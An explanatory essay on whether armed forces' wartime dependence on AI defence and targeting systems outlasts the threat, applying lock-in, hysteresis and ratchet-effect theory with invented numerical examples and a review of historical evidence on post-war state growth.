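# Wartime reliance on AI defence systems and whether it lasts after the threat passes

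## What does it mean to depend on an AI defence system?

Wartime reliance on AI defence systems is the need that armed forces develop, usually while under attack, for machines and software that find threats, pick targets or fire with little human action. Some of this technology is old. Mines explode without anyone's command, and for decades warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) software for targeting is newer. The US military began to build it into its work nearly ten years ago through Project Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, discusses press reports that American targeting staff in the 2026 war with Iran used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting platform.

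A state under threat has good reason to adopt AI defence systems quickly, but whether it can give them up when the threat passes is a separate question. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that patterns now forming in the development and use of autonomous weapons may become hard to reverse unless states agree on binding rules. One could equally expect treasuries to stop paying for systems the army no longer needs once the fighting ends. Which expectation is right depends on what keeps a system in place, and "dependence" can refer to several different things that might do so.

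### Three kinds of system

People who argue about military AI often treat very different systems as one thing. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) points out that an objection to one type of system may not apply to another. The same is true of dependence, since a force may find one system easy to give up and another nearly impossible.

An automated defence system detects, tracks or engages threats with little or no human action at each step. A warship's close-in gun, for example, uses radar to detect a missile and a computer to calculate its path and fire, while a sailor watches with a hand near the switch. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Israel's Harpy drone, in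 service by the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. A decision-support system leaves the formal decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes tools that flag information, forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend actions. An example is a program that searches drone footage and gives an officer a ranked list of likely launch sites.

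The ship's gun is both an automated defence and an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon and the ICRC both count weapons that a supervisor can override as autonomous. Neither definition requires AI. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) instead distinguishes automated machines, which follow fixed if-then rules, from autonomous ones, which make probabilistic guesses. By that standard, much of what the ICRC calls autonomous is merely automated. The distinction has some bearing on dependence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that older weapons such as the Harpy behave predictably, whereas systems built on machine learning can lose accuracy over time or in unfamiliar surroundings. A force that uses the newer systems therefore needs fresh data and continuing technical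 support, which makes it more dependent on whoever supplies them.

How autonomous a system is also depends partly on its settings. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Decision-support software can become more autonomous in practice. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead an officer to passively approve whatever the software recommends. The unit may then have nobody left who could decide differently, even though a human formally makes the decision.

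Defences enter service more easily than other autonomous weapons. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vessels and vehicles from sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review if they fire only at objects, not people, though they still need to pass ordinary procurement checks. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, so the rule may change.

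### The cost of taking it away

A force depends on a system if losing the system would make the force seriously less capable. Its dependence can be measured by how much protection it would lose while the system is off, how much money and time a substitute would take, and what the substitute would still do less well.

Heavy use of an AI system does not prove dependence on it. According to RUSI, the US Defense Logistics Agency cites more than 200 uses for AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment. Those numbers show how widely the agency has spread the technology, but not what would happen if someone switched it off. Fuel might stop reaching the front, or clerks might go back to spreadsheets. Even a headquarters that runs every report through a language model might lose only an hour a day without it.

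A ship can also depend on a weapon it rarely uses. Its close-in gun may never fire in combat, and would seem unimportant if judged by use, but without it the ship would have no protection against a missile that had got past its other defences.

The only direct way to find out how much worse a unit would perform without an AI defence system is to observe it when the system is switched off in an exercise or fails by accident. Short of that, one can check whether the unit has a substitute that would work now, with its current staff and equipment. A procedure in a manual that nobody has practised for five years is weak evidence that the unit could cope.

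### Four layers of dependence

A force can depend on an AI system at four levels: the supplier, the platform and its data, the function itself, and the people who could do the work by hand.

Supplier dependence is dependence on one company's product, and it ends if another product can take its place. The Pentagon has tried to limit it by buying from several companies. RUSI puts the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at $800 million. The June 2026 memorandum, as summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), calls for AI from diverse suppliers and for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Having diverse suppliers makes it easier for the military to switch companies. The contract terms don't help with switching, but they make it harder for a company to withdraw.

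An army that uses a supplier's model also depends on the platform around it. Claude worked inside Maven, which runs on Amazon's servers. Maven gathers data from many sources on a single screen and has tools for tracking objects, matching weapons to targets and estimating civilian harm. An army that swaps one language model for another keeps all of this, but one that replaces the platform has to reconnect every sensor and move years of records into a new format, if it has the right to take them. Even changing only the model can involve more than the software. A RUSI analysis describes Anthropic's separation from the Pentagon as a disentanglement of assets, personnel and knowledge, and rejects the idea that anyone could just unplug the model.

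Functional dependence means that the force cannot do the task without AI, whichever company provides it. The usual cause is speed. If forty drones arrive within two minutes, a crew that needs thirty seconds to judge each one will fail, and changing suppliers won't help. Planners think this dependence may spread. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, quotes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, which says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

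Finally, a unit has something to fall back on if its soldiers can still read a raw radar picture, plot a track and assign a gun. Maintaining those skills takes practice, which competes with other training for time. According to RUSI, under the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, the officials who oversee programme costs may review any exercise that leaves out AI. This incentive makes sense if the aim is to spread AI, but it also makes rehearsing without AI harder to justify.

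A change at one layer can leave the others untouched, so whether dependence can be reversed rarely has a single answer. A defence ministry may end a contract in an afternoon and have a rival's model running within months, but it would still need AI as much as before, even though it no longer depended on the original supplier. Experienced crews take longer to replace, because part of what they know comes from years of watching real skies and because somebody has to teach the newcomers. If the instructors have left too, the ministry must rebuild its training programme before it can train new crews.

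Every other layer of dependence is also harder to reverse without trained people. The Altius drone is a small-scale example. An air force could order a switch from supervised autonomy to human approval, but the order can be carried out only if there are enough trained operators to approve each attack. With practised crews in reserve, even reliance on a single supplier is tolerable, because the unit can work by hand while it looks for another.

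### When has a threat passed?

To test whether reliance on a system outlasts the threat, we need to know when the threat ended, which is seldom clear in war. We can say a threat has passed when the attacks the system was meant to stop have become so unlikely that the state would no longer adopt the system to counter them.

A ceasefire may not mean the threat has passed. The launches stop, but the other side still has its launchers, stocks and factories, and may be using the quiet to rearm. If an army keeps its defences running in those months, that is hardly a sign of unhealthy reliance on them. An enemy's defeat is a clearer end to the threat, at least when it destroys the arsenal along with the will to use it. Even then, a neighbour or an armed group may acquire any weapons that survive.

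Sometimes a new threat replaces the old one, and an army uses a system it bought to stop one country's ballistic missiles against another country's drones. This may be good luck, or officials may have been looking for a reason to keep the system. Which it is depends on how well the system does the new job. If the army would have chosen cheaper jammers had it not already owned the missile defence, then the missile defence is the wrong system for stopping drones.

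It is hardest to tell whether a threat has passed when officials declare it permanent. The American targeting doctrine links the possible need for full autonomy to the pace of future war and to adversaries' progress in AI. Neither has an end date, and a peace treaty would not remove either. The claim may be true, but a state that reasons this way can never observe that the threat has gone. An outsider therefore has to look at narrower measures, such as launches per month, enemy stocks, production and deployments near the border.

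A lull in attacks could mean that the enemy has lost interest, or that the defence works so well that attacking is pointless. In the second case, removing the system would bring the attacks back.

### Withdrawn, worth keeping, or locked in

Once the threat has fallen, a state may withdraw the system, or keep it because its benefits still outweigh its drawbacks. It may also keep a system whose drawbacks now outweigh its benefits, because withdrawing it would cause even greater problems. Only this last outcome is lock-in, in which a choice persists although a better alternative exists.

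A hypothetical air-defence battery guards a power station. Before the war, sixty soldiers ran it by hand. When the enemy began sending drones in swarms too large for the crew to sort, the army installed an automated system that twelve soldiers supervise. The system costs $8 million a year more to run than the manual crew did, but in wartime it is well worth the money because it prevents $100 million a year more damage than a good manual crew could.

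Call that extra protection *V*, in dollars a year at the current level of threat, and the extra running cost *C*. Let *K* be the one-off cost of going back to manual work, including the risk during the changeover, and *T* the number of years over which the army plans. If *V* is greater than *C*, the system is worth keeping. If *V* is smaller, leaving saves (*C* − *V*) × *T*, and the army will leave only if that saving exceeds *K*. With a five-year plan the battery could end up in any of these positions (in millions of dollars):

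| After the war | *V* | *C* | *K* | Saved over five years by leaving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm peace, manual crew still in practice | 1 | 8 | 5 | 35 | Withdrawn |
| Ceasefire, enemy keeps its drones, manual crew gone | 15 | 8 | 60 | −35 | Kept, worth its cost |
| Firm peace, manual crew gone | 1 | 8 | 60 | 35 | Kept, locked in |

Once the manual crew is gone, the battery depends on its AI system equally under a ceasefire and in a firm peace, because removing the system costs $60 million in both cases. Under a ceasefire this dependence does no harm, since the army would want the system anyway, so dependence alone is not lock-in. In a firm peace, what the army did with its soldiers during the war entirely determines whether it withdraws the system or is locked in.

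Whether an army is locked in also depends on how far ahead it plans. Leaving would cost $60 million and save $70 million over ten years, so an army that plans ten years ahead would pay to leave. A ministry that budgets only a few years at a time may stay locked in.

An army may keep running an AI defence system after a war because the system is worth keeping or because the army is locked in. It is worth keeping if the army would still choose it, at its running cost, when a practised manual crew was ready to take over. If the army would choose the crew instead, it is locked in. The test uses running cost rather than the full purchase price because a system already paid for can be worth running even when a new one would not be worth buying. It assumes a practised crew because a crew that has not practised for years will lose to the system in any trial, and the army will wrongly conclude that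 it needs the system when the crew lost for lack of practice.

The best evidence would come from a trial comparing the system with a crew that had first been given time to retrain. Without one, an observer can watch what the army does when the system becomes easier to leave, for example because a rival company offers to convert the battery's data for free or experienced gunners return from another front. If the army promptly drops the system although the threat has not changed, the difficulty of leaving had kept it in place. If the army keeps it, that strengthens the case that the system is worth its cost. So does seeing commanders reduce the system in quiet sectors and reinforce it where attacks continue, since they are evidently still weighing protection against expense.

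The reasons given in budget papers can help show why a system is kept. Funding requests based on attack rates and interceptions suggest that it is still useful, while those that focus on missing staff, incompatible data and penalty clauses suggest lock-in. But officials have a strong incentive to write the first kind whatever the real reason, and they can always add the chance that war will resume, which belongs in *V* but which nobody can audit. Outsiders may not see the papers. DefenseScoop noted in 2026 that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies its autonomy policy to particular weapons, so outsiders will often have to rely on cruder signs, such as who is still being trained to do the job by hand.

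## Why might dependence outlast the threat?

The air-defence battery described earlier was locked in because going back to manual work would have cost an assumed $60 million. Economists and political scientists have theories about where such costs come from and why people put up with them. They call a process path dependent when earlier choices change the costs and benefits of later ones. They call it hysteresis when an effect persists after its cause has gone. For example, an army might adopt a system when the threat is high and keep it after the threat has fallen too low to have justified buying it.

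Most of this work is about typewriters, railways and firms, so applying it to military AI is only an illustration. The numbers below are invented to show how the mechanisms work.

### Why later buyers follow earlier ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of lock-in. He first set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected it over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

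In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each has to choose on arrival because their old machine has worn out. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, because experience in use leads to more efficient and reliable versions.

For an S buyer, A is worth a basic amount *a_S* plus a bonus *s* for every earlier adopter of A. B is worth *b_S* plus the same bonus for every earlier adopter of B, and *b_S* is larger than *a_S*. If *n_A* and *n_B* people have already adopted each technology, the S buyer goes against its own preference and picks A when

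*a_S* + *s* × *n_A* > *b_S* + *s* × *n_B*

which rearranges to

*n_A* − *n_B* > (*b_S* − *a_S*) / *s*

Suppose the S buyer's preference for B is worth 6 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The threshold is then 6 / 0.5 = 12. When A is ahead by exactly 12 adopters, the buyer has no preference, and at 13 it chooses A. After that, every buyer of either type chooses A, so the lead can only grow.

R buyers have a similar threshold, and they all choose B once B is far enough ahead. Since each new arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S, A's lead goes up and down like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. Sooner or later it crosses one of the two thresholds, but nobody can predict which. Arthur showed that the winner may be the technology that would have served everyone worse in the long run, even though each buyer made a sensible choice at the time.

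War changes the order in which buyers arrive. Let A be an automated targeting system and B a slower one that leaves more of the work to trained people. If buyers arrived at random, the chance that the first thirteen would all be type R is about one in 8,000. Under attack, nearly every unit that needs equipment needs speed, so nearly every buyer is an R. In a footnote, Arthur describes this pattern, a limited run of R buyers followed by an endless run of S buyers, and he thought it was the most common case in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language that engineers chose for good reasons in the 1950s and that later proved hard to leave.

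With the numbers above, whether the automated system outlasts the war depends on how long the war lasts. If ten units adopt the system before peace comes, their experience adds 5 to its value for the first peacetime buyer. That is less than the 6 by which the buyer prefers B, so it buys B, later buyers do the same, and the automated system fades out. If twenty units adopt it, their experience adds 10, and every peacetime buyer chooses the automated system, although each would have preferred B without that added value.

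Delay also makes the result more expensive to change. After twenty wartime adoptions, the next buyer would choose B if offered a subsidy of just over 4, but after twenty more adoptions the subsidy would have to exceed 14. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

Path dependence could explain lasting reliance on military AI if the technology becomes more attractive as more units adopt it. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) lists four conditions that the economist Brian Arthur thought would produce this effect, and each has a plausible military counterpart. The first is a high set-up cost, such as that of connecting hundreds of sensors to a platform, which an army pays once however many units use it. The second is learning, since developers can improve the software using records of each engagement.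 The third is coordination, since a battery gets more from its tracking software if the neighbouring battery can read the same tracks. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives a similar example, in which a railway gets more from a track gauge that connecting lines also use. The fourth is expectation. A young officer who thinks the whole army will settle on one platform will learn that platform, which makes the army more likely to settle on it.

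There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Arthur points out that hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the good dam sites first. Automated air defence could also become less useful as it spreads if interceptors run short, or if the enemy studies the most common system and builds drones to get past it. Two technologies can also share a market for a long time when their users' circumstances differ. Cotton mills went on using two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. An army might similarly keep manual crews in sectors where attacks are slow and targets are hard to tell from civilian aircraft.

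In Arthur's model, buyers choose once and keep what they chose. The model can therefore explain why an army goes on buying automated systems after a war, but not when it would scrap one it already owns.

### Why an owner keeps what it would no longer buy

The economist Avinash Dixit noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that firms wait to invest until prices are well above their costs, and that once in business they may keep operating through long periods of losses. A model he published in 1989 explains both behaviours by assuming that a firm pays a one-off cost to enter and another to leave.

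Let *W* be the yearly running cost, *K* the cost of entry, *E* the cost of exit and *r* the interest rate. (The battery example used *K* for the cost of exit.) Let *P* be the system's yearly value, which for an army is the extra protection it gives over a practised manual crew. We assume for now that the owner expects *P* never to change.

A yearly gain of *P* − *W* that lasts for ever is worth (*P* − *W*) / *r* today. Entering pays if that is more than *K*, so the army should adopt the system when

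*P* > *W* + *rK*

If *P* later falls below *W*, staying means a yearly loss with a total cost today of (*W* − *P*) / *r*. Leaving pays if that is more than *E*, so the army should drop the system when

*P* < *W* − *rE*

Suppose the system costs $10 million a year to run, $40 million to adopt and $60 million to leave, and the interest rate is 10%. The army should adopt it once it is worth more than $14 million a year, which is the running cost plus a year's interest on the cost of adopting. It should drop it once it is worth less than $4 million a year, which is the running cost minus a year's interest on the cost of leaving.

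Now suppose a war raises the system's value to 20 a year and a ceasefire lowers it to 8. The army adopts the system and then keeps it. A neighbouring country that stayed out of the war may face the same threat, which makes the system worth 8 a year to it too, but it won't buy the system. The two countries' defences differ only because one of them fought a war.

Keeping such a system is not always lock-in. Between 10 and 14, the system is still worth its running cost, so it makes sense to keep it even though it is no longer worth buying. Between 4 and 10, the army is locked in.

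The exit cost can rise during the war as soldiers' manual skills lapse. If it rises from 60 to 100, the exit threshold becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the army will keep the system until it adds no protection. At an exit cost of 120, the threshold is −2, and the army would keep a system that protected it slightly less well than a practised crew could. A later section examines the evidence on whether soldiers lose these skills, and how fast.

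The example so far assumes that the army knows how dangerous the future will be. Uncertainty makes it slower to leave. Suppose a system is worth 3 a year, just below the exit threshold of 4. If its value is certain to stay at 3, keeping it for ever costs a net 7 a year, or 70 in total at 10% interest, so the army should pay 60 to leave.

But suppose the army will learn in a year whether the value will settle at 0 or 6, with equal chances, so the average is still 3. If the army waits, it loses 7 over the year. If the value then settles at 6, the army keeps the system, at a total cost of 40. If the value settles at 0, the army leaves and pays 60. Those two costs average 50, so the total cost of waiting is 57 in a year's time, or about 52 today. Leaving at once costs 60, so the army should wait, even though it should leave immediately if the value were certain to be 3.

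A ceasefire that might collapse leaves an army in this position. If the doubt returns every year, the army always has a good reason to wait one more year, and it may run the system for a decade without anyone having decided to keep it. The army is also reluctant to drop the system because, if it does so too early, it will incur the entry cost of 40 again to readopt it.

Uncertainty also makes a firm slower to enter. A firm that doubts demand will last can gain by waiting, so uncertainty raises the entry threshold as well as lowering the exit threshold. An army under attack can't wait, and its system may be worth far more than any reasonable entry threshold anyway. It therefore adopts the system without the delay that protects a firm from bad investments, and then has the same reasons as a firm to put off giving it up.

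Helen Weeds, in *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (1999), modelled research with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon it quickly as profits decline, sometimes while it still expects to make money. If defence ministries behave like the firm in her model, they might quickly cancel AI projects that have not yet produced anything once peace comes, while keeping the systems that soldiers already use. Cancelled prototypes after a war would then be poor evidence that the army could give up the systems in the field.

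### Why governments are slow to change course

Markets can sometimes correct a bad choice, because someone with a better product can raise money and take the old product's customers. Pierson argues that governments correct bad choices less readily, because they face little competition, find it hard to learn from results, plan over short periods and work under rules designed to resist change.

Defence fits much of this description. A citizen who thinks the army is wasting money on an obsolete system cannot take her taxes to another army. Learning is also hard, because defence has no equivalent of a market price to show that a policy has stopped being worthwhile. An automated defence that nobody attacks provides very little evidence about its value. Pierson cites research which found that, in settings this unclear, people take in information that fits their existing views and filter out the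 rest. Officers will therefore treat a quiet year as support for what they already believe, whether that is that the system deters attacks or that the danger has gone and the system is no longer needed.

Dixit's formula shows why a short-sighted government is much less likely than a far-sighted one to drop a system after a war. Pierson tells how David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused in 1981 to take on the long-term finances of Social Security because he saw them as "some other guy's problem". A politician who cares little about later years is in effect using a high interest rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% in the example lowers the exit threshold from 4 to −2, so the army keeps the system even when it is worth nothing. The entry threshold also rises, from 14 to 18, but a serious war will easily push the value past 18, so the short-sighted government still adopts the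 system in wartime.

Governments also deliberately make some decisions hard to reverse. Politicians know their opponents may soon be in office, so they write rules that will bind their successors. A defence minister who expects a successor to cut an AI programme might sign a ten-year contract with heavy penalties for leaving, which raises *E* in the model. Pierson adds that people in authority can use it to write rules that give them more authority. The Pentagon's policy of letting cost officials review exercises without AI may have this effect, whatever its purpose.

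Pierson concedes that international relations is one of the few areas of politics with real competition. An army that keeps a useless system may suffer for it in the next war. But decades may pass between wars, so competition corrects such mistakes slowly, and fear of a rival may push an army to keep AI it would otherwise give up. The section on whether rivals can stand down together discusses that pressure further.

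His other concession is that a government can order everybody to change at once. His example is Britain's official switch to metric measurement, which he thinks a market might never have managed. But that switch was fairly cheap, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. A defence ministry could use the same power to put every unit on a new data format on the same day, which would solve the coordination problem in Arthur's model. A determined ministry can therefore end dependence that rests mainly on shared formats. If dependence rests on lost skills, ending it would also take years, because soldiers can't relearn a skill on order.

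Pierson gives good reasons to expect persistence, but his evidence does not concern weapons. Some of it comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex). Of the forty founded before 1900, nineteen stayed above that level for at least fifty years. That is an impressive record, but more than half fell short of it. Long life also doesn't prove that an organisation was stuck, since some of these groups may have stayed useful to their members. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it serves a purpose, but it would be just as careless to assume that an old defence system survives because nobody can get rid of it. We need historical evidence, not theory, to tell whether governments shrink back after a war or keep part of what they gained,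 as the ratchet effect predicts.

### The keyboard and the submarine reactor

The standard example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that his typewriter's type bars would jam less often. Remington made about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers had to follow. August Dvorak's rival keyboard of 1932, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on.

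The economic historian Paul David made the story of the QWERTY keyboard famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He stressed that manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because rearranging the keys had become cheap, while retraining typists stayed expensive. An army that has built its training around one AI system might likewise find the software far easier to replace than its soldiers' habits.

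The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They accepted that QWERTY had lasted but argued that nobody had shown it to be worse. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a wartime US Navy trial in which Dvorak himself may have been involved. They preferred a 1956 government test, in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout did no better than typists given extra practice on QWERTY. If the two keyboards are about equally good, QWERTY's survival did little harm.

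An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, still presents both QWERTY and the VHS video format as inferior technologies that won, although, as Pierson acknowledges, critics have contested many such cases. The design of the 1956 test is more useful for military AI. The test gave both groups of typists more practice, which separated the benefit of training from the benefit of a keyboard, and a fair trial of an automated battery needs the same precaution.

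Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) describes a case closer to defence. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. Cowan traced their dominance to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose this design in the early years of the Cold War. The naval programme gave American manufacturers experience and public money before gas and heavy-water designs had a comparable start. When electricity companies began to order reactors, those manufacturers already knew how to build light-water ones, and every order taught them more. Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best design for power stations.

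His study shows that a choice made for urgent military reasons can set the standard for a use nobody had in mind at the time. It has the same weakness as the keyboard story, because nobody can know how well gas-cooled reactors would work today after equal investment. The possible harm was to electricity companies. The navy wasn't trapped by its old decision, because a compact reactor still suits a submarine. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a police force or border agency adopting a wartime targeting platform because the supplier already has it working.

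### Would it be a mistake?

In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis turned their criticism into a general test that distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but leaves nobody worse off. In the second, people come to regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. In the third, people knew a better option was available and still took the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree cases are real inefficiencies. They expected these to be rare, because anyone who can see a better option can usually make money from it. Pierson explains that in a market, patents and property rights should let investors collect the later profits of a technology that loses money at first, so they will support it through the early losses.

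Much wartime dependence would be first-degree. For example, if a ministry picks one of two equally good tracking programs and keeps it because everyone has learned to use it, the country loses nothing.

Second-degree dependence is probably the most common result of decisions made under attack. Suppose a ministry closes the school where gunners learned to work by hand because it needs every soldier at the front. The war then ends two years sooner than anyone expected, and the ministry is left with a system it no longer needs and nobody who can replace it. The decision was reasonable, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the result inefficient. But the next government still faces an exit cost of 100 instead of 60, whether or not its predecessor was to blame. Pierson similarly objects that explaining why societies end up where they do requires studying unavoidable mistakes as well as avoidable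 ones.

A case is third-degree only if the ministry had a better choice that it knew about and could afford. Suppose it could have kept a small reserve of gunners in practice for $3 million a year, or $15 million over a five-year war, holding the exit cost at $60 million. If peace then reduces the system's value to nothing, the reserve saves $40 million. Ignoring interest, the reserve is worth having if the ministry puts the chance of such a peace above 15/40, or 37.5%. The actual threshold is lower, because practised gunners are also useful during the war when the system breaks down or the enemy jams it.

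A ministry that lets those skills lapse today could not easily claim ignorance of the risk, since the Red Cross and others have publicly warned that reliance on autonomous weapons may become hard to reverse. It might still argue that it had no choice. A large army fighting far from home can usually spare a few gunners and an instructor to maintain them, but a small army defending its own cities may not be able to.

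Liebowitz and Margolis's reason for expecting such errors to be rare is weak here. Their reason is that an investor who pays for a good technology early can own a share of its later earnings. A commander who gives up gunners for a reserve gets little from it if the system works, and the saving goes to a minister who takes office years after the war. No one can buy a share in that saving, so no one has a financial reason to press for the reserve.

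Third-degree errors can also happen after the war, when the danger has clearly gone and the pressure of combat is no excuse. For example, a short-sighted minister might keep a nearly worthless system even though a better option is known and affordable, because the money would come out of this year's budget while most of the benefit would go to later governments.

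## Do states give back the powers and spending they take on in war?

Economists have tried for decades to measure how much of a state's wartime growth lasts, and an AI defence system kept after a war would be one case of it. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) found that British public spending had grown in steps, with the big steps coming in the world wars. Spending rose from roughly an eighth of national output just before the First World War to about a quarter soon after it, and rose again with the Second World War.

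They called this the displacement effect. In ordinary years a government can't spend much more than it already does, because voters have a settled idea of how much tax is bearable. In war, people accept taxes they would have refused in peacetime, and by the time the fighting ends they are used to paying them. The government can then cut the army and spend much of the money on something else. Perlego's *Public Expenditure* notes that states also build factories and transport links for war production and do not dismantle all of them afterwards, so they own more than they did before.

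The effect concerns total state spending, so money moved from artillery shells to pensions still counts as spending the state has kept. The effect is therefore poor evidence that armies keep their weapons after a war.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued more broadly that crises leave the US government larger than it would otherwise have been, first in an article, *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (Higgs, 1985), and then in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divided a crisis into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment and normal growth again. The ratchet occurs in the fourth stage because the retrenchment is incomplete.

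Suppose an index of government's size stands at 100 when a war begins and would have reached 110 by the war's end even without the fighting. The index rises to 200 during the war and falls to 130 afterwards. The ratchet is then 20, because ten of the extra thirty points would have come anyway. This gap counts as a ratchet only if it lasts. If government grew more slowly after the war until it returned to its old path, the war would only have interrupted its growth along that path.

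Higgs cared more about what governments are allowed to do than about how much they spend. A state that hires more soldiers at the market wage is only expanding something it already does, but one that drafts soldiers or seizes raw materials has taken a new power. He suspected that governments prefer such powers in wartime because they hide the cost of the war. Taxpayers can see exactly what they have paid, but the budget doesn't show what conscripts lose by serving for low wages.

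Many scholars had blamed officials and their clients for the state not handing everything back, and Higgs thought there was some truth in this but that it left too much out. A wartime agency employs people who want to keep their jobs and serves people who want to keep its services. Friedrich Hayek added that the officials running a programme often hold most of the expertise for judging it, so a legislator who consults the experts will hear that it should continue. But this does not explain why courts read the constitution differently after a crisis. It also does not explain why ambitious politicians leave so many wasteful programmes alone, when Senator William Proxmire won a good deal of attention by giving out "Golden Fleece" awards for them, though perhaps the reason is that most voters don't object.

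He therefore gave a large role to changes in belief, which he compared to changes in technology. People get better at whatever they practise. Under wartime controls, officials improve their information systems and their rules for allocating materials, while learning how to make markets work better more or less stops. Citizens notice that the direst warnings have not come true, since elections still take place on time even though the government decides who may use rubber.

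An automated air-defence battery could change beliefs in the same way, in addition to the learning effect in Arthur's model. If the accidents that critics predicted do not happen, the public may discount the critics after the war as well. Higgs admitted that a crisis could also strengthen the opposition, and he left the question of which side had won to historical research.

### What the statistical tests found

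Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, ran one of the first large tests. They used long series of government spending and tax revenue for Britain (from 1700), the United States (from 1792), France (from 1815) and Japan (from 1878), all ending around 1980. They modelled how each series normally moved from year to year, then estimated whether a war changed its course and whether the change lasted. Global wars, the most intense and extensive in the record, tended to produce abrupt and permanent increases, while most other wars between states produced temporary ones. The permanent increases occurred in civilian as well as military spending, and some came before 1900, so the modern welfare state cannot be their only cause.

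Later work on the United States found weaker evidence of a ratchet. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, initially found four ratchets in federal spending since 1800, after the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. He then removed war-related spending and adjusted for each year's budget resembling the last. Only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly, and both fell close to a point early in the twentieth century when the underlying growth rate of government changed. Something other than war may have caused that change. Rockoff (1998), in *The Peace Dividend in Historical Perspective*, also found little sign of a ratchet in civilian public spending around several American wars.

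Sweden raises the same doubt, since it built a large state without fighting in either world war. In an argument about Higgs on an Econlib blog (2014), one reader answered that Sweden had still lived through the crises of those years, and that its spending also fell only part of the way back after 1945. If he is right, Sweden is evidence for a ratchet driven by crises in general, but little evidence about the effects of combat.

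Financial crises do not seem to cause lasting growth in government. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) studied 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and mostly found no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government five or ten years after a crisis. Inflation and currency crises tended to be followed by less regulation.

In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) found that wars in roughly the same period permanently widened the scope of government regulation but had no systematic effect on government's size. That fits Higgs's emphasis on powers rather than budgets. It is also compatible with Rasler and Thompson's work on global wars, since none took place from 1965 to 2010. On this evidence, a short campaign such as the 2026 air war against Iran might change the rules about what software may do while leaving American spending much as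 it was.

Taxes are the clearest case of a wartime increase that outlasts the war. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) reports that federal taxes rose from 9.8% of GDP in 1941 to 17.3% in 1943, and were still at 14.7% in 1946. Its follow-up, *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (2025), estimates that from 1931 to 2002, taxes rose by about 2.5 points when defence spending rose by ten points of GDP, but fell by only 0.4 points when it fell by the same amount.

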